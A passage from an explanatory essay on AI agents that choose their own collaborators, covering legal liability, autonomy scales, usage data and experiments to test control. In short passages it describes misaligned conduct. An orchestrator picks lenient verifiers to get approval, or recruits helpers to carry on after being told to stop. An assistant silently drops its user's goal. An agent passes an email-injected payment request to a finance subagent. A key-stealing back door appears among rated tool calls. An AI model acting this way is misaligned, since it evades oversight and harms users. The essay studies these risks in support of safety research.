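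Prakash also made 600 attempts to break the protocol, in six categories, and it rejected them all. His tests and those by Dantuluri and Sundi show that the software can enforce a limit quickly once someone has set it. The tests don't measure how often people set the wrong limit, how many tasks fail because a permission is too narrow, or how much time people spend approving requests. Those problems probably matter much more than the few milliseconds that enforcement takes.

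Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 MCP servers that found none with authentication, so any program that could reach one could use it. MCP has since added an optional login system based on OAuth, but it protects only the servers whose operators adopt it.

### Who is liable?

In law, an agent is normally a person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under their control. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that software can't give that agreement. Someone can still be responsible for what the software does, though. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a court would probably treat an AI agent as an instrument of the organisation that set it up and gave it credentials.

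A case against Air Canada supports the same conclusion. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for incorrect information from its website's chatbot, but South and colleagues report that the judge disagreed because the chatbot was part of the airline's own systems. The case didn't involve a helper chosen by the chatbot, so it doesn't settle who is liable when an agent delegates.

In the Lisbon example, the traveller may still owe the hotel for the non-refundable room. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an agent's actions can bind a person if the other side reasonably believed that the person had authorised them. How courts will apply this to AI agents is uncertain. A signed delegation token could help the traveller, because a hotel that could read "cancellable rooms only" in it would find it harder to claim that it believed she had authorised the booking.

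US law on electronic contracts may offer less protection. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, can release a person from a mistake they made while dealing with an automated system that gave them no way to correct it. That rule may not apply here because the assistant made the mistake.

The traveller might instead try to recover the $600 from the company behind her assistant. Under the *Restatement*, a human agent needs authority to appoint a subagent and is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. If courts applied this rule to AI, the assistant's provider would be responsible for the hotel agent and could then seek compensation from that agent's operator. This resembles the chain of liability that Tomašev and colleagues propose. But it depends on contracts between the companies, and an assistant that finds another agent on the open web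 may not have created a clear contract. The provider's terms of service may also limit what she can claim.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests dividing liability according to who could best have prevented the harm. The agent's provider would be liable when the agent exceeded its permissions, the platform when it was negligent about basic security, and the user when she knowingly overrode a required warning. Under this proposal, the traveller's claim could depend on whether her condition about cancelling counted as a limit on the agent's permission or only as a preference.

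Lawmakers have not settled the question either. In February 2025 the European Commission announced it was withdrawing its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their claims. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, covers software, but it deals with injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help someone who had only lost money on a hotel room.

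Criminal cases would be even harder, because many crimes require intent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) concludes that when a user's agent takes on further agents, intent would be difficult to establish across several levels of instructions. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviews proposals to change the law, including one to require AI agents to refuse illegal orders and another to let them make contracts and bear responsibility themselves. It notes that these proposals rely heavily on the common law used in countries such as the US and Britain and leave out other legal systems, although a chain of agents could easily cross several legal systems in a single booking.

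## Is choosing one's collaborators a kind of autonomy that matters for safety?

People who worry about autonomous AI agents may mean different things by "autonomous". Some mean that an agent acts without anyone approving each step. Others mean that it chooses how to reach a goal somebody has given it. The most far-reaching kind of autonomy would be choosing the goal as well.

An agent can have one of these kinds of autonomy without the others. Suppose the traveller's assistant in the Lisbon example has to ask her before every payment, but can hire any agent and make the bookings in any order. It has a wide choice of means under close supervision. A script that buys the same train ticket every Monday without asking has no supervision and no choice of means. Neither has chosen its own goal. The assistant would be choosing one if it decided that she ought to save her money and stopped looking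 for flights without telling her.

An agent that picks its own collaborators is choosing means. The dispute is over whether that alone makes it harder to control.

### Open and closed delegation

*Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 1998) proposes defining an agent's autonomy by the kind of delegation it receives, including how precisely the client specifies the task, whether the agent may delegate part of it, and who checks the result.

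Falcone and Castelfranchi's 1999 paper, *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, describes two extremes of delegation. In closed delegation, the client specifies everything and the agent only carries it out. "Reserve room 12 at this hotel for these three nights and pay $540 with this card" is nearly closed. In open delegation, the client asks for a result and leaves the plan to the agent, as in "find me somewhere to sleep near the venue".

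Open delegation is often necessary because the right plan depends on local or recent information the client doesn't have, such as which rooms are free tonight. The models in the AGENTORCH tests faced a similar problem when they had to write a whole plan before seeing any results.

Falcone and Castelfranchi also distinguish three levels of autonomy. An agent with executive autonomy only carries out someone else's plan. An agent with planning autonomy can make its own plan for a given goal, and one with goal autonomy can have its own goals. An agent that decides which others to call, and in what order, is exercising planning autonomy.

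### Choosing one's own goals

Philosophers usually reserve "autonomy" for something closer to the last of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes it as governing oneself, guided by motives that are in some sense one's own. Freedom, by contrast, is the ability to act on one's desires, wherever they came from. By that distinction, a larger agent pool gives an orchestrator more freedom but no more autonomy.

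In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of what makes a motive one's own, based on the desires people have about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants a drug but wishes this desire didn't control him. According to notes on Frankfurt from Pomona College, the addict's will isn't free because it isn't the will he wants to have. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who doesn't care which of his desires moves him to act but can still reason carefully about how to get what he wants. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but philosophers later adopted his account as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*.

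A trained orchestrator could be much like a wanton, because it can plan skilfully without any attitude towards the goal. A written statement that it endorsed the goal would prove little, since training can produce the endorsement as easily as the plan. Critics of Frankfurt raise a similar problem about people. Manipulation can shape what people think of their desires as well as the desires themselves, and testing those thoughts against still higher ones leads to an infinite regress. Some philosophers therefore also ask how a person came to have a desire. An orchestrator would probably fail that test, because a developer set the reward to produce certain preferences.

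The philosopher Gerald Dworkin eventually dropped the requirement that autonomous people identify with their motives. His later account requires the ability to change one's preferences and act on the new ones, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* explains. He also accepted that someone could autonomously choose to live by other people's orders.

Autonomy in the philosophers' sense doesn't imply disobedience, and an agent can be dangerous without that kind of autonomy. An agent that pursues a goal nobody gave it is a problem for control whether or not it has reflected on that goal.

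### Scales for AI agents

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, measure autonomy by what the user still has to do. Their scale has five levels, each named after the user's role:

1. Operator. The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. Collaborator. Both of them plan and do the work, and the user can take over at any time.
3. Consultant. The agent leads, but asks for advice and preferences.
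4. Approver. The agent turns to the user only when it gets stuck or needs consent for an important action.
5. Observer. The user can watch the agent and switch it off, but can't otherwise intervene.

Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's ability and its tools. An agent with only a calculator can run all day unsupervised, while one with many tools may have to ask before using them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly separates autonomy from an agent's "action space", everything it can reach through its tools and permissions. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) lets companies use the five levels to rate the risk of their own agents, and calls for stricter governance at higher levels.

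This scale is hard to apply to teams of agents, because Feng and colleagues allow an agent's user to be another agent. A subagent that asks its orchestrator before every step would count as having little autonomy, even if no person ever saw its requests. If an auditor rated each agent separately, a team could look well supervised even if its members were only supervising one another.

Feng and colleagues also propose certificates in which an outside body states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A change in the agent's tools or surroundings can invalidate the certificate. An orchestrator that finds new tools or creates helpers as it works could therefore invalidate its certificate before finishing the task.

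They suggest finding an agent's level by having it attempt tasks alone, then with more and more help, until it succeeds often enough. The least help it needs determines its level. This seems to measure ability more than design. An agent that could do everything alone would get the highest rating, even if its developer had built it to ask first.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate agents on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect their surroundings), goal complexity and generality. Dividing up work counts mainly towards goal complexity, which runs from 0 to 5. At level 3 an agent breaks a goal into subgoals, and at level 4 it must balance and order many subgoals. It can generate its own goals only at level 5, so an agent can be an excellent orchestrator without reaching the top of the scale.

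Efficacy depends on how much an agent can affect its environment and on what kind of environment that is. An agent with intermediate impact has an efficacy rating of 2 if it acts in a simulation, 3 if it affects the world only through people, and 4 if it acts on the physical world directly. An orchestrator that delegates to an agent with a robot arm could therefore gain efficacy without any change in its own supervision.

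The table places four designs on these scales. The placements are approximate, because none of the three frameworks rates these designs.

| Design | User's role | Openness of the delegation | Goal complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | Usually observer, since nobody approves each choice | Nearly closed: pick one model from a list | 1: a single goal, pursued directly |
| Trained orchestrator | Depends on its permissions | Open: choose the subtasks, workers and order | 3 or 4 |
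| Agent that creates helpers | Depends on its permissions, but the helpers' user is the agent | More open: design the workers too | 3 or 4 |
| Leaderless group | Observer in most of Anthropic's experiments | Open for each agent, with nobody planning the whole | 3 or 4 for each agent |

The router's individual choices get the least supervision, but it also has the least to decide. The leaderless group is the hardest to place on the scales, because they rate single agents. In Anthropic's test with incompatible instructions, each agent started with its user's goal, yet some groups settled on an outcome that no user had requested.

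### Autonomy in use

A scale describes how much autonomy an agent could have. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how much autonomy people actually give the company's models, using records from Claude Code and from developers' own agents.

The median stretch of work in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds before the model stops. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was steady and didn't jump when new models came out, so users' growing trust and ambition probably contributed.

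Delegation can distort this measure. Subagents working in parallel finish sooner, so a session with 20 of them could appear less autonomous than one agent working slowly.

New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with at least 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to monitoring them, and advises against rules that would require a person to approve every action. The model also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification, which it does more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

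Anthropic then had Claude rate nearly a million tool calls by developers' agents for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10. These are averages for some types of action:

| Type of action | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Checking that a computer system is working | 1.1 | 8.0 |
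| Hiding a back door that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |

An action can evidently be risky without much autonomy, and vice versa. Anthropic expects that many of the riskiest types of action, such as the back door, were security tests. About 73% of tool calls seemed to involve a person in some way, though that is probably an overestimate, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible.

These figures don't show that autonomy is harmless. People probably give agents more freedom where mistakes matter less, which would make autonomous actions look safe. Anthropic also had to examine each call separately, so it couldn't see whether an agent had chosen its collaborators or what effect that had.

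### Is a learned order still a human order?

People choose the reward, the training tasks and the agent pool, which all influence the order an orchestrator learns. Moonshot, for example, gave a reward bonus for starting subagents in parallel. One could argue that a developer who sets a reward fixes the order as surely as one who writes a script, though less directly.

But a reward leaves many choices to the orchestrator. Every plan that led to the right answer earned the Conductor the same reward. With seven workers and up to five steps, it could choose among 19,607 sequences of workers, before counting the different subtasks it might write. It learned from the results to have Gemini and Claude plan while GPT-5 wrote the code, without Nielsen and colleagues telling it to. Orchestrators have also worked with models that weren't used in their training, so their developers could not have chosen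 those sequences in advance.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a leading AI textbook, define autonomy in a way that supports this reply. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* quotes them as saying that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of what it perceives and learns. By this definition, an orchestrator that has learned from its own attempts which model writes better code is more autonomous than a Contract Net node that preferred nearby managers because someone had written that rule.

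The human origin of the reward matters for deciding who should answer for the system, as when a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot. It is much less useful for predicting or correcting the order. When a script sets the order, a person can read it and change one line, but to change a learned order, a developer has to alter the prompt, the pool or the training, then run the system again to see what happens.

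An orchestrator that chooses its workers in an order nobody predicted is still pursuing a goal that somebody else set. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) describes researchers who object to full autonomy in the sense of an AI being free to set or change its own objectives, but an orchestrator doesn't need that freedom to choose its workers.

Means and goals are harder to separate when a person's aims conflict. If the traveller wants a cheap trip and a short journey, and no flight offers both, the assistant has to decide which matters more. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* treats adjusting objectives within limits as a weaker power than setting them freely, but warns that the distinction may be very fine. People may also want to make some of these decisions themselves.

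An agent can also depart from its instructions in order to be helpful. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe several degrees of this, which the hotel booking can illustrate:

| Kind of help | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Exactly what the client asked | Books the hotel she named |
| Overhelp | What she asked and more | Also books a taxi from the airport |
| Critical help | Gets the result she wanted in another way | Books a similar hotel because hers is full |
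| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest she hadn't considered, without completing the task | Books nothing because a strike is likely to close the airport |

The traveller might be grateful for the last of these from her own assistant, but probably not from a hotel agent she had never heard of, especially if her assistant had already bought the flight. Falcone and Castelfranchi warn that an agent can ruin a shared plan by changing its own part without considering the rest. The more agents an orchestrator brings in, the more of them can reinterpret the request.

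### How choosing the means could weaken control

Choosing collaborators can expand what an agent can do. An agent that can't make payments may be able to ask one that can, like the orchestrator that passed a request from an email to a finance subagent. A list of an agent's own tools can therefore understate what it can do.

Letting agents choose their collaborators can also make the result harder to predict. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe a trade-off in which an agent that is better at solving problems and choosing between options is also more likely to do something its client didn't expect. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) says that with less oversight, agents have more room to misread what users want. When each agent makes its own plan and sees only its own part of the job, there can be nobody who knows the whole plan. A person who wants to stop the work safely may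 need to know how the parts fit together.

Responsibility also becomes harder to trace, partly because the client may not be the one who checks the work. Falcone and Castelfranchi note that the client, the agent that did the work, a third agent, or nobody might check the result. An orchestrator that can freely choose its collaborators may also get to decide who checks their work, if anyone does.

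The choice of verifier probably matters most for control. If a task ends when a verifier accepts the result, an agent can finish sooner by choosing a lenient one. In TRINITY, the orchestrator chose which model acted as verifier, but it was trained on whether the final answer was right, so it got no reward when the verifier approved a wrong answer. A system trained on the verifier's approval instead would have an incentive to choose lenient verifiers, and narrow permissions wouldn't remove that incentive.

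Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, make a broader argument that risks to people grow as they hand over control. The team works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They describe five levels:

| Level | What the model controls |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs |
| Router | Which of several paths the program takes |
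| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, when and how, and whether to continue |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, including new code that it writes and runs |

An orchestrator with a fixed pool fits the second-highest level, where people still decide which functions exist.

Mitchell and colleagues examine 14 values and find that risks to safety, privacy and security rise with each level of autonomy. Greater autonomy can also bring benefits, such as more help with less guidance. They see no clear benefit in full autonomy and recommend systems that people keep some control over. Some researchers want fully autonomous systems because such systems could help explain human intelligence or offset human error. Mitchell and colleagues reply that even a very general AI should remain under some human control.

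The evidence comes from research papers, product descriptions, surveys and news reports. It shows plausible ways for harm to occur, but doesn't measure how much more often harm occurs at one level of autonomy than at another.

Their argument also depends heavily on what an agent can reach. They define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". Codex routinely writes and runs code, but it does not meet this definition when a sandbox confines that code. They point out that at lower levels of autonomy, developers control what code an agent can access and can block it from contacting outsiders. This supports using sandboxes and permissions more strongly than it supports fixing the order of the work.

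Whether fully autonomous agents exist yet also depends on the definition. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) states that none are in operation. This claim is easier to defend under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition, which requires an agent to perform all tasks without oversight, than under one that requires only unconstrained code.

### Why goals and permissions may matter more

A fixed workflow can do serious harm without choosing anything. If a faulty script pays each of 10,000 $50 invoices twice, it overpays by $500,000, far more than an orchestrator would lose by choosing a poor translator. Once someone notices the script's error, it is easier to reproduce and fix than the orchestrator's.

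Mitchell and colleagues end with a case that illustrates this, although they use it to argue against giving up human control. In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared warning systems and discovered the mistake. The danger came from a false warning, and no AI agent was choosing its tools or collaborators. The case is good evidence for having people check before an irreversible action, whoever or whatever set the order of the earlier steps.

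Removing an approval step may also change the risk less than it seems to. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money alone with one that needs a user to click "approve". If the user can easily supply the click, the two agents pose similar risks, even though a safety test that counts only unaided success would rate the first as more dangerous.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the agent's effects are fully contained, its abilities are significantly limited and it is reliably aligned with what people want. Feng and colleagues see possible uses for agents at the observer level, such as in a closed simulation or on work so complex that people would introduce mistakes. In both accounts, how much autonomy is acceptable depends on the damage the agent could do.

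Still, an orchestrator that chooses its helpers also influences which agents receive permissions, and people can't review a helper they don't know about. The choice of helpers therefore matters for control even if most of the damage comes from permissions. It matters much less when the pool is small, every worker has the same narrow permissions and a person has chosen the checker.

### Testing the two views

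Most experiments on orchestrators measure success and cost, so they provide little evidence about harm. A better test would give one model the same tasks and tools in four versions, with the order either fixed or chosen by the model, and with either narrow or wide permissions. The rates of harmful actions below are invented to show what each view would predict.

| Version | If only permissions matter | If free choice matters too |
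|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, narrow permissions | 1% | 1% |
| Free order, narrow permissions | 1% | 2% |
| Fixed order, wide permissions | 5% | 5% |
| Free order, wide permissions | 5% | 15% |

Such a test would need about 2,300 runs of each version to reliably distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 2%. It would need only about 140 to distinguish 5% from 15%, so it would make sense to start with wide permissions in a sandbox.

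Researchers could test predictability by asking developers, before each run, which agents the orchestrator will call and what those agents will be able to do. To test responsibility, they could give investigators the logs of failed runs and measure how often the investigators find the decision that caused the failure. If people did much worse with a free orchestrator than with a fixed workflow, even with equally detailed logs, that would suggest that free choice weakens control. Similar results for both would strengthen the case for focusing on permissions.

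An orchestrator's choice of verifier deserves its own experiment. Researchers could offer it a strict verifier and a lenient one at the same price, and see whether it came to prefer the lenient one during training. They could also tell it to stop and see whether it recruited helpers to carry on. Recruiting helpers after being told to stop would be more worrying than an unusual order of work, because the orchestrator would be using its choice of collaborators to get around an explicit instruction.

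Evidence from real use would help too, but Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate calls from developers' agents into complete sessions. With linked records, researchers could compare similar tasks done with different amounts of freedom, which would reduce the bias caused by people giving agents more freedom on safer tasks. After an accident, investigators could rerun the task in a sandbox with the same permissions but a fixed order, and see whether the harm still occurred.
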